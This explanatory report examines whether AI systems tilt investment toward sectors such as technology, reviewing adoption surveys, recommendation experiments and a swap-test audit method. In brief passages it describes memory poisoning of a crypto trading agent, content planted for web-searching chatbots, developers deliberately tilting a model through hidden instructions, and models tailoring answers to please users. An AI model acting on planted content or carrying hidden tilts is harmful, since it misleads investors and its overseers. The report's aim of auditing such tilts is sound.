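# Detecting AI systems that steer corporate capital allocation and investor sentiment

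## What does it mean for AI to steer capital, and by what routes could it happen?

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in many decisions about money. Individuals ask chatbots which shares to buy, analysts use them to summarise company reports, trading firms feed their output into automated strategies, and managers consult them about where to expand. Most of these tools run on a small number of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and write. If the models' answers favour the same part of the economy, they could move capital there without anyone deciding to do so. This would be hard to detect because a sector can attract money for many reasons unrelated to AI.

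### From an answer to a factory

Suppose a million people with savings ask one of three or four chatbots where to invest. The answers vary in tone and detail, but most name semiconductor makers. If 100,000 of these people act on the answer and invest $5,000 each, they invest $500 million in total. Suppose they put 40% of that money into semiconductor shares instead of the 30% they would have chosen without the chatbots. That adds $50 million to demand for the sector.

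The $50 million reaches the stock exchange as buy orders, and the price rises until enough holders agree to sell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as reading news and then placing an order) manage the savings of many clients. The simulation uses a rule from earlier research on trading that price pressure grows with roughly the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling, so four times the excess demand moves the price about twice as far. The pressure fades as other traders supply shares.

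Investors who buy existing shares pay the previous owners, so none of this money goes to the semiconductor makers. A company receives cash from its shares only when it issues new ones. A higher share price can still affect what a company builds, because it lowers the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding the business. To raise $1 billion for a factory, a company must issue ten million new shares at $100 each, but only about 9.1 million at $110. Its existing owners give up less of the firm, so a project that looked slightly too expensive may now go ahead. How strongly companies respond to their share prices in practice is a separate empirical question, and a price rise that fades within a week is unlikely to change what they build.

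### Four routes

Advice to investors is the most visible route. Until recently, investors had to go to a broker to act on a chatbot's answer, and some products still work that way. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot can read the balances and investments in a customer's linked accounts but cannot change them. In September, Robinhood (2026), a US broker for individual investors, announced agents inside its app that research the market, build strategies and place trades. The customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and watched a demonstration in which the user chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Roberts also raised the possibility that agents might move into or out of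 an asset together. Robinhood says that hosting the agents is not financial advice, and that their suggestions resemble what a customer might hear from a friend or find on the internet.

AI can influence investors who never open a chatbot, through the research and commentary they read. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) that financial firms increasingly use AI for investment research and for sentiment analysis, which scores how favourable a text is. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch market regulator AFM, gives two examples from earnings calls, where managers present results to investors. Companies use AI to anticipate analysts' questions and polish their remarks, and Bloomberg sells AI summaries of the calls to investors. AI can therefore shape both a company's remarks and the summary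 that a fund manager reads. A summariser that regularly kept a sector's growth plans and left out its debts would give everyone who relied on it too favourable a view of that sector.

In automated trading, a program turns information into orders with little or no human reading in between. Machine learning is already widespread in algorithmic trading, but the AFM judged in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not. Robinhood's plans include standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. In Kohli's simulation, views shared by many agents mostly moved money between securities and crowded it into particular shares. Market-wide selling came mainly from automatic rules, such as cutting risk whenever volatility rises. A lean toward one sector is therefore a different problem from a market crash, even where the same agents contribute to both.

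AI could steer capital through companies' own planning, which bypasses the stock market. A manager may ask an AI system which product line to expand, which region to enter or which competitor to buy, and spend the company's cash accordingly. AFM sketches a related case where a private equity firm preparing to sell a company uses AI tools to follow comparable deals and profile possible investors. Such decisions produce no orders on an exchange, and an outsider may see only the finished investment.

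### Three links and a benchmark

Steering is a systematic effect of AI output on where capital goes, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition is causal because it compares the actual allocation with the one that would have occurred without the AI output. Nobody can observe that second allocation directly, so a claim of steering depends on three linked claims: the model's output is systematically biased, people or programs act on it, and capital goes somewhere it otherwise would not have gone.

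Each link can fail while the others hold. A chatbot may favour semiconductors in every answer, but its users may ignore it. Users may follow the advice but buy what they would have bought anyway. Or they may change their purchases, while larger investors who think the shares are overpriced sell to them until the price returns to its earlier level. An experiment on a model can test only for a tilt in its answers, and a survey of users provides little evidence about prices.

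A sector tilt is the difference between two weights:

tilt = AI weight − benchmark weight

The AI weight is the share of a portfolio that the system gives to a sector. The benchmark is the allocation against which the auditor measures it. Suppose a system recommends putting 30% of a portfolio into technology shares, and take three invented but plausible benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Technology weight | Tilt |
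|---|---|---|
| A world share index | 25% | +5 points |
| A domestic share index | 35% | −5 points |
| What these customers held before | 20% | +10 points |

The same recommendation favours technology by the first measure and disfavours it by the second, and both calculations are correct. An auditor who chooses the benchmark after seeing the results can reach either conclusion, so the auditor must choose it beforehand and match it to the question. Index weights show whether the system departs from how investors as a whole have placed their money. Customers' earlier holdings show roughly how far the advice would change their portfolios. For questions that don't involve a portfolio, such as whether a company's prospects are good, the benchmark is the answer the evidence supports, and reasonable analysts may disagree about what that answer is.

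Another weakness of index weights is that most share indices weight companies by market value. If money that follows AI advice has already raised a sector's price, the sector's weight in the index has risen too, so the measured tilt shrinks as the effect on the market grows. Weights also sum to 100%, so the tilts across all sectors sum to zero. If technology gains five points, other sectors must lose five in total, and those sectors may matter as much to a regulator as technology.

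### Forecasts, herds and manipulation

When a sector rises after chatbots recommend it, the recommendations may have caused the rise, or the chatbots may have forecast it correctly. For example, if electricity demand is growing and a chatbot suggests power companies, their shares may rise because their earnings are strong, with or without the chatbot. Both explanations can be true at once, since buying by users pushes up the price and makes the forecast look better than it was. Separating the two requires an estimate of what would have happened without the advice, which a good record of predictions cannot provide.

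Herding means many investors trading the same way at the same time, more often than chance would produce. It happens either because investors copy one another, as when people buy a share because they have seen others buying it, or because each investor separately follows the same signal. Chatbots make the second kind easier, because they can give many unconnected investors the same answer at about the same time.

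Market data rarely separate the two kinds of herding cleanly. In April 2025 an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to AFM, the S&P 500 index of large US companies swung within minutes from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the story. AFM treats the episode as a feedback loop that trading models helped to drive. Some traders and programs presumably reacted to the post and others to the rising price, so both kinds of herding may have been at work. Herding doesn't always involve AI, though, and AI can also steer capital without herding. For example, one large pension fund that relies on a single AI tool could redirect a great deal of capital by itself.

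Market manipulation is misconduct in which someone sends the market false or misleading signals. In spoofing, for example, a trader creates an appearance of demand by placing orders they don't intend to trade on. Steering can happen without deception or a wrongdoer. The two overlap when someone deliberately biases a model to move a price, and market abuse law fits some of these cases poorly.

### Where a tilt could come from

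Training data are the most innocent source of steering. A model learns from what people have written, and some industries attract far more writing than others, much of it enthusiastic. Recent prices may matter as well. Kohli cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that language models' forecasts of returns extrapolated recent gains and losses about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. Such a model will tend to recommend assets that have recently risen in price.

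Commercial interests could also lead AI to steer capital, which AFM lists under conflicted objectives. An AI developer may profit from spending on AI, and a broker may earn more when its customers trade more. Business arrangements can also narrow the range of opinion without directly favouring any sector. Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026, which gives customers a reason to use it, and sells add-on data feeds, including one that tracks which stocks are gaining attention on social media. These arrangements aren't evidence of bias, but they make it more likely that many agents will rely on the same model or data.

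Outsiders can also plant content. Chatbots that search the web draw on pages that anyone can edit or post to. AFM cites a 2025 analysis by the firm Profound in which the discussion site Reddit accounted for over 6% of the citations in Perplexity, an AI search service. A promoter who fills a popular forum with praise for a company may reach investors who ask a chatbot about it. AFM also describes research in which attackers inserted false entries into the stored memory of a cryptocurrency trading agent, and the entries continued to influence what the agent did.

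A developer, or a business that builds on the developer's model, could also create a tilt deliberately, through training or through instructions the user never sees. An answer that favours semiconductors may look the same whatever the cause. An auditor can therefore measure a tilt without knowing its origin, but needs further evidence before accusing anyone.

### How many investors ask, and how few models answer

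Estimates of how many investors use AI depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. In June 2026 YouGov surveyed 854 Americans who invest without a financial adviser, and 14% said they used AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies. The share was 25% in Generation Z and 4% among Baby Boomers. *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (Hedge Fund Alpha, 2026) reports a much higher figure from an Investing.com survey of 938 American investors, 62% of whom said they had used AI tools to help with investment decisions. Having ever used a tool is a broader measure than naming it as a source of information. Growth over time cannot explain the gap, because *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) had already found that nearly half of 2,175 retail investors were using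 generative AI.

European figures vary just as widely. Structured Retail Products reported that an autumn 2025 survey for the French regulator found 11% of French investors had turned to AI for investment decisions. In June 2026, the regulator still described adoption as limited and AI as mainly a supplementary source (AMF, 2026). In Britain, the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* gives results from 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or would consider buying them. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing.

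How many investors act on AI output matters more for steering than how many ask AI for advice. The closest figure comes from *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025), which reports a survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries by the trading platform eToro. In that survey, 19% said they chose or changed their holdings with the help of AI, up from 13% the year before. The FCA also found that 38% of its respondents thought it fine to invest on the basis of AI output alone, though they may not do so themselves.

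Delegating the trade itself to AI is rarer. Robinhood reports that more than 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of its total, have opened accounts for AI agents since May 2026. The Information found over the summer that customers were mostly experimenting with these accounts, and that some used them for research rather than trading. Robinhood also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, but not all of these uses are trades, because the tools also supply market data.

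The supply side is far more concentrated, though how much depends on the measure. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. In October 2026, ChatGPT drew 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, a combined 93%. Web visits exclude app use. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites the research firm Sensor Tower, which put ChatGPT's share of users at 46.4% at the end of May. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) gives ChatGPT a much higher share, 76.85% in April, but it measures how often chatbots send people to other websites. No published figure covers investing questions alone.

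Professional users may depend on the same few companies. Kohli cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers took 88% of business spending on models in 2025. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, draws on responses that ESMA and national authorities collected from 728 firms. OpenAI made up 20% of provider mentions, but Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* points out that mentions are not market shares, and that a firm can reach one company's model through another company's cloud. Firms that contract with different suppliers may therefore be using the same model.

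Kohli converts concentration into an effective number of independent voters, which is the number of independent opinions that a group of correlated opinions is worth. The calculation starts from the sum of the providers' squared market shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' views is personal to the client and that 48% of the remainder is common to all providers. With Statcounter's shares, which give the leading provider 80.5%, the sum is 0.66 and the effective number is about 2.0, no matter how many millions of clients the agents serve. Statcounter's figures probably overstate the concentration because they count referrals. Similarweb's shares give a sum of 0.40 and an effective number of about 2.4. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise the effective number only to 3.5, because Kohli's model treats so much of the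 variation in agents' views as common to all providers.

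## Do AI models favour particular sectors when asked where to invest?

Most published experiments find that language models favour technology when asked where to invest. Models released in 2026 still do so in some tests, but how strongly they favour it depends heavily on the question. Several of the experiments lack a suitable benchmark, so they can show that a model often names technology but not whether it does so too often.

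### AI as the default answer

The most recent experiment tests whether models favour the AI industry. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) put 100 questions to 11 models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026. Each question asked for five ranked options in investment, study, careers or start-ups, and none mentioned AI. A typical one was "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI, or a close relative such as machine learning, appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists. Where it appeared, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first.

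AI appeared in 41% of the investment lists, compared with about 99% of those on study and start-ups. This is partly because ten of the 25 investment prompts asked about asset classes or portfolio strategies, to which AI is an unlikely answer. A model that named AI in every answer about sectors and themes, and in no other, would score 40%. The 41% is therefore a poor guide to how often models name AI when users ask specifically about sectors. An earlier version of the paper, which covered older models, reported investment figures of 70% for proprietary models and 52% for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

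That earlier version called the result a bias. The current version calls it prominence, because there is no agreed standard for how often AI should appear in a list of good investments. If AI companies really are among the best prospects, a fair adviser would name them often. The wording of the prompts may also affect the result. Trabelsi and colleagues ask for the top, best or most promising current options in every prompt, and they cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. A retired person looking for a safe place for their savings might get a very different list.

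To test a model for bias, researchers need a correct answer to compare with its output, and wage records provide one. Trabelsi and colleagues used data from H-1B visa applications, which American employers file for skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same year, occupation, industry, state and official wage level, and asked each model to estimate the pay. On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

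They then ran a swap test, exchanging the two job titles in each of 495 matched pairs while keeping the location, occupation code and other details the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2% on average. The AI jobs did pay slightly more, but the models' increase exceeded the real difference by about 7%. Similarly, the models overestimated how many students completed AI programmes, relative to the recorded numbers, by 28% more than for neighbouring computing programmes.

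These results justify calling the models biased about salaries and student numbers. They are weaker evidence of bias about shares, since a model could overrate AI jobs and still value AI companies sensibly. The swap also replaced the whole job title, and the new title may suggest seniority or specialised skill as well as AI.

### Equal arguments for buying and selling

Shares have no agreed correct price, so Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, controlled the evidence instead. They chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 index for five years, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write arguments for buying and for selling each one. Every argument predicted a price move of 5%, either up or down. Six other models then read equal numbers of arguments on each side and had to choose between buying and selling. Each model made the choice ten times per company, with the arguments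 in a new order each time, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise three times. They scored the answers as follows:

score = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

A score of 0 means an even split, and 0.5 means that the model bought three times out of four.

| Model | Technology score | Lowest-scoring sector | Gap between highest and lowest sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
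| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | Consumer defensive, 0.74 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | Financial services, 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | Financial services, 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | Consumer defensive, 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | Consumer defensive, 0.02 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | Consumer defensive, −0.23 | 0.36 |

Technology scored highest in every model except Llama 4 Scout, where energy was slightly ahead. Consumer defensive companies, which sell everyday goods such as food, usually came last. Llama and DeepSeek would buy almost anything. GPT-4.1 was close to neutral overall but had one of the widest gaps between sectors, buying technology shares 56.5% of the time and consumer defensive shares 38.5% of the time. An auditor who checked only whether a model was too optimistic overall would have missed this gap.

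The abstract of the paper's first version, from July 2025, listed large companies and contrarian strategies as the preferences that most models shared. The version published in November added technology stocks. The scores support this addition, and the gap between the highest and lowest sectors was statistically significant in all six models. However, picking the two extremes from eleven sectors after seeing the scores makes a significant result easier to obtain. It is more persuasive that technology repeatedly ranked at or near the top than that any single test was significant. Energy was often close behind, and in Gemini the difference was only 0.01.

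Some of the apparent preference for technology could be a preference for very large companies, many of which are technology companies. Every model scored the largest quarter of companies above the smallest quarter, and Lee and colleagues report size and sector separately.

The test of investment style compared a momentum argument, that a rising share will keep rising, with a contrarian argument, that a share will reverse its recent move. All six models preferred the contrarian argument, although Gemini's preference was tiny.

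Lee and colleagues then took the sector or size group that each model favoured most and gave the model more arguments against its usual choice than for it, such as three against two. The models changed their decision almost every time when they saw only opposing arguments. They did so much less often when the prompt included any supporting argument, and the drop was especially large in Llama and DeepSeek. In a separate test on investment style, the opposing arguments predicted price moves of up to 15% while the supporting ones predicted 5%, yet most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time. This kind of preference could persist in a research tool that reads news about a company, because that news is usually mixed.

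Neither experiment is a good guide to how chatbots behave when they reason at length about a portfolio. Lee and colleagues say their design is limited in what it can reveal about reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because these models may detect how the researchers constructed the evidence. Trabelsi and colleagues switched reasoning off, or to its minimum, in the models that offered the setting.

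In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked four of Alibaba's Qwen models which of two American companies was the better investment, without giving arguments for either. They presented each pair in both orders, then averaged the probabilities a model assigned to its choices to measure its confidence in each of about 150 companies. Confidence rose with market value and other measures of size. Its relationship with profitability and growth was weaker and less consistent.

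A company's sector accounted for 16% to 31% of the variation in confidence, and its narrower industry for 52% to 67%. The industry figure probably exaggerates the effect. If 150 companies fall into many small industries, industry averages will fit the data fairly well even when industry has no effect on the models' confidence. The models' answers about technology companies changed most between types of question, such as those about risk and those about growth, so a tilt that appears under one prompt may shrink under another.

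### Complete portfolios

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of full recommendations, but it covers models from 2024 and earlier, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It collected 567,000 responses from seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using prompts that varied details such as the user's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance. Microsoft was among every model's three largest stock recommendations by amount. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of its stock money into Apple.

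Zhi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally and approaches 1 when it recommends one product almost exclusively. Stock recommendations averaged 0.95. The benchmark is an equal amount in every share that the model named at least once, so a fund that tracked the market would also have a high score, because market values are very unequal. The 31.6% figure for Apple is better evidence of a tilt, because Apple's weight in broad American indices has never been close to that.

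In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. They compared the resulting 270 portfolios with a benchmark fund that tracks shares worldwide. On average, the chatbots put over 5 percentage points more into technology than the fund did, and over 8 points more into consumer cyclical companies such as carmakers and retailers. They also put more than 93% of their share investments in the United States, compared with 59% for the fund. Some of the technology tilt may have come from this preference for American companies, because American indices contain more technology than world indices do.

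When Winder and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the portfolios were even more concentrated in the same two sectors. Telling ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes, such as a lack of diversification, cut the technology allocation by 8% and the consumer cyclical allocation by 9%, although overall concentration stayed above the fund's. Zhi and colleagues tried four prompting techniques, two of which told the models to be fair, but the Gini index fell by only 0.02 on average. Naming the specific fault may work better than asking for fairness, though the two studies measured different things.

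Models from late 2025 produced much larger tilts when asked a more ambitious question. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, have collected stock recommendations every day since August 2025. They ask models either to build a portfolio that will beat a market index over the next year or to manage an existing portfolio actively. The models are ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

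Semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the average portfolio in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia, while Gemini's median portfolio held 4.5 stocks. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), the portfolios grew more concentrated as the models managed them, and many sectors were missing.

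*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) also studied GPT-5.2, using prompts that people had written themselves, and reached almost the opposite result. The researchers estimate that following the advice would lead more of these people to hold diversified share funds, save more and reduce their exposure to shares as they age. A fund that tracks the whole market has no sector tilt relative to market weights. MIT Sloan, where Choukhmane teaches, adds that the chatbots let portfolios drift. The investments that have risen most then take up a growing share of the money, so a sector tilt could still develop slowly.

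What the prompt asks for probably explains much of the difference. Nobody can beat an index by holding it, so a prompt that asks for a market-beating portfolio rules out an index fund, the most diversified answer. Whether chatbots push money into technology overall therefore depends partly on how many people ask for stock picks and how many ask for general financial advice.

### Why models might lean toward technology

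The most common explanation for sector preferences is that the training data contains more text about some sectors than others. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), an opinion article, applies this explanation to individual companies. A model may be more cautious about a small industrial company with improving profits than about a famous technology company, simply because its training data contains less about the small one. Lee et al. and Zhi et al. offer similar explanations for their results, but neither group measured the text their models were trained on.

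Carlin and colleagues come closer to testing whether media attention drives AI recommendations. The companies in their AI portfolios had received an average of 156,800 news articles each, compared with 16,500 for the average company in their data. They were also about 15 times as large by market value, and large companies attract more news. Regressions in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* identify media attention as a major driver of the recommendations. This is still a correlation, since good prospects could lead to both more news coverage and more AI recommendations.

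The earlier version of Trabelsi and colleagues' paper contains a more direct clue. A language model represents each word or phrase as a long list of numbers, and phrases it treats as related tend to have similar lists. The researchers compared the names of 14 academic fields with phrases such as "The leading academic discipline" and "The most disappointing academic discipline". Across 12 open-weight models, artificial intelligence was on average the closest field to the positive, neutral and negative phrases alike. This suggests that the models readily bring up AI whatever the question, which doesn't necessarily mean they favour it. That explanation fits the recommendation lists better than the salary results, where the models did overvalue AI.

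Recent returns could also produce a tilt, because the companies that have risen most will appear most often in the recent text a model draws on. Carlin and colleagues' portfolios leaned toward shares that had already risen. Winder and colleagues found that chatbots put up to 27.9% of a portfolio into the three shares that investors had traded most over the previous three months, compared with 9% for the world fund. Kohli cites work by Chen and colleagues on models extrapolating past returns, which is consistent with these findings.

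Lee and colleagues found that models prefer contrarian arguments, which seems to contradict this. Both findings can hold if a model names past winners because they are familiar, not because it predicts further gains. An explicit argument about price trends may trigger textbook warnings against chasing them, while a request for five good shares does not. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, so it remains a guess.

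Training toward agreeable answers is the least well supported explanation. Developers train models to give answers people prefer, and Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that this rewards answers that sound helpful and ambitious. They add that developers usually instruct a model to identify itself as an AI assistant, which might also make it favour AI. The earlier version of their paper seemed to support this kind of explanation, because proprietary models overestimated AI salaries about 2.4 times as much as open-weight models did. In the current version, an AI job title raised estimates by similar amounts in both groups, 9.5% in proprietary models and 10.5% in open-weight ones.

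Agreeableness could explain why Lee and colleagues' models were so ready to buy, but it would raise the scores of all sectors and so doesn't explain the gaps between them. Agreeableness could matter more when users reveal what they want to hear. In Winder and colleagues' experiment, the money in heavily traded shares ranged from 0.7% for some cautious investors to 38.2% for some who welcomed risk. Some of that difference is appropriate, since a cautious investor should hold a different portfolio. But the same tailoring may give a user who is already excited about technology a more concentrated portfolio than one who isn't.

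### Market weights and sound forecasts

Models might favour technology companies without being biased, either because technology is such a large part of the stock market that any sensible portfolio would contain a lot of it, or because they forecast, with good reason, that these companies will do well. Few of the experiments can rule out both explanations.

| Experiment | Comparison | Can it rule out market weights? | Can it rule out a sound forecast? |
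|---|---|---|---|
| Trabelsi and colleagues, top-five lists | None | No | No |
| Trabelsi and colleagues, salaries | Recorded wages | Yes, but only for jobs | Yes, but only for jobs |
| Lee and colleagues | Equal arguments on both sides | Yes | Only in part |
| Dimino and colleagues | Company finances | No | No |
| Zhi and colleagues | Equal amounts in every product | No | No |
| Winder and colleagues | World share fund | Yes | No |
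| Carlin and colleagues | S&P 500 and similar shares | Yes | Only in part |

Market weights are the easier explanation to rule out. Carlin and colleagues found that the models' portfolios had a substantially different industry mix from the S&P 500, so the models were not simply copying the index. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model judged one company at a time, and a company's weight in the index gave it no reason to buy.

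Dimino and colleagues found that the Qwen models preferred companies with more free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. This correlation could reflect sound judgement, but it could also be another effect of size, because free cash flow is an amount in dollars and large companies generally have more of it.

Some direct evidence supports the view that AI systems' forecasts are sound. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports on a portfolio of the 20 large American shares that an AI system ranked most attractive each day. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the portfolio returned the equivalent of about 46% a year. It did not lean significantly toward shares that had recently risen, so following past winners can't explain the result. Professional investors don't sustain returns nearly that large, and these may not last once other traders adopt similar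 methods.

How a user asks also affects the quality of the forecast. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) compared AI portfolios with Spain's IBEX 35 index. Portfolios based on simple questions had almost no advantage over the index after adjusting for risk. Those based on prompts that led the models to reason step by step beat it by an average of 3.04% a month. Sound forecasting is therefore a more plausible explanation for sector preferences in a carefully designed professional system than in a chatbot's answer to a household's one-line question.

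Carlin and colleagues report the returns most relevant to households. They recorded each recommendation before anyone knew the outcome, so the models could not have drawn on later prices in their training data. The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7% over six months. When the researchers compared each share with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage fell to a statistically insignificant 0.6%. The models had chosen a type of share that did well, but showed no clear skill in choosing among shares of that type. Six months is too short to tell whether the choice of type was foresight or luck.

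Lee and colleagues' design removes any reason in the prompt to prefer technology, but a model could still break the tie using its own knowledge, for example that technology profits have grown quickly for years. Its choice would then be a forecast, and possibly a good one. The results with unequal arguments are harder to defend this way, because a model with only a mild preference should give way when most of the evidence points in the other direction. To run an equivalent of the salary experiment for shares, researchers could ask models to forecast the earnings of matched companies in different sectors, then compare the errors once the companies had reported.

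## How can an auditor test one AI system for a tilt, accidental or deliberate?

The basic method is a swap test, in which the auditor changes one detail of a question, such as a company's sector, and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers have run such tests on salaries, career advice and market forecasts, but finance has no agreed version. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) found no standard framework for assessing bias in financial uses of language models.

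An auditor has to look outside the test for evidence of what caused a tilt, such as in the system's instructions, the firm's contracts and the web pages the system read.

### The procedure

Suppose a broker offers an AI assistant that answers "buy" or "don't buy" when a customer describes a company. An auditor wants to know whether the assistant favours semiconductor makers over food producers.

1. Fix the benchmark before seeing any answers. Here a neutral assistant would answer "buy" equally often under both labels. The auditor also decides how large a gap would matter, say five percentage points.
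2. Write several hundred descriptions of invented companies, covering sales, profits, debt and prospects, that would be believable in either sector.
3. Submit each description twice, in separate conversations, once as a semiconductor maker and once as a food producer. Change nothing else.
4. Vary the wording of the question, using the same set of wordings for both labels.
5. Repeat each prompt several times, because a model can answer identical prompts differently, and take the majority answer.
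6. Compare the two answers to each description, and test whether the changes go one way more often than chance would produce.

Writing the descriptions is the hardest part, because the same figures can mean different things in different sectors. Sales growth of 8% a year would be excellent for a food producer but disappointing for a semiconductor maker during a boom, so a good analyst might also respond to the label. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by using balanced arguments that all predicted a price move of the same size. They also had a separate model write the arguments, since models can favour their own text. The separation was incomplete, because that model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same family as one of the models they tested.

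Even a perfect swap shows only how much a label moves the model's estimate, not what the right estimate would be under the new label. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their salary experiment.

Company names are harder to swap than sectors because a name brings in everything the model learned about the company during training, and much of that may be relevant. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of product recommendations, found that well-known brands were recommended almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but lost this advantage as soon as the products differed in quality. A test with identical descriptions may therefore exaggerate how much a name matters when the model has real financial data. Lee and colleagues found preferences that were harder to shift, so it makes sense to test unequal descriptions as well. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing*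 (2026) advises firms to mask company names and dates where appropriate. An auditor can run the same descriptions with and without names and treat the difference in results as the names' total influence, justified or not.

Auditors need to word test questions carefully because models can respond differently to the same facts when they are presented differently. *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 48 models 25 investment questions, each in a neutral and a slanted form. One version described a bond as having a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating, and another described it as having a 10% chance of losing that rating. The models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the framing was positive.

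CFA Institute reports a similar experiment with 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. Using the prompt to explain framing bias to the models did little to reduce it. Rewriting the prompt by hand to give both positive and negative views worked best, and a separate model that screened prompts for slanted wording helped in most cases. If an auditor's semiconductor questions mentioned gains and the food questions mentioned losses, the wording alone could create an apparent tilt.

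### A worked example

Suppose the auditor tests 400 matched pairs, each of which is one description under two labels. The assistant answers "buy" for 232 semiconductor makers and 200 food producers, or 58% against 50%. The pairs break down as follows:

| | "Buy" as food producer | "Don't buy" as food producer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy" as semiconductor maker | 140 | 92 | 232 |
| "Don't buy" as semiconductor maker | 60 | 108 | 168 |
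| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

In 248 pairs the label made no difference. The evidence comes from the other 152, where the answer changed. If the assistant had no preference between the labels, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 76 in each direction. In fact 92 changes favoured the semiconductor label and 60 the food label. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, divides the gap between these counts by the square root of their sum:

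z = (92 − 60) / √(92 + 60) = 32 / √152 ≈ 2.6

A neutral assistant would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. The estimated tilt is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14. The auditor has good evidence of a tilt toward semiconductors, but can't be sure that it exceeds the 5-point threshold chosen in advance.

When only a few answers change, the auditor should calculate the exact probability of getting such a one-sided result by chance. In one test from *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), an audit method for AI travel agents, only eight decisions changed across 270 pairs, all toward accepting the agent's offer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

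The 1% figure in the semiconductor example holds only if the auditor chose those two labels beforehand. If the auditor instead compared eleven sectors with food and reported the largest gap, a simple correction would divide the usual 5% threshold by eleven, giving about 0.45%, and the result would fail.

A test of this size can also miss a real tilt. If the assistant had said "buy" equally often under both labels, the results from 400 pairs would still have been consistent with a tilt of about six points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point tilt, the auditor would need roughly 7,500 pairs, assuming a similar share of answers changed between labels.

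### Paraphrases are not new companies

Counting each rewording of a question as a new pair can overstate the evidence, because it adds no companies to the test. Suppose the auditor asks about each of the 400 companies in five wordings and counts 2,000 pairs. If every wording produces the same answers, the changes become 460 and 300, and z rises to 160/√760, or 5.8. The probability of such a result by chance appears to fall from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 100 million.

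Usually the wordings agree only in part. The standard correction divides the number of pairs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between results for the same company. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.6, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,000 pairs carry about as much information as 590 independent ones. A z of 5.8 shrinks to about 3.1.

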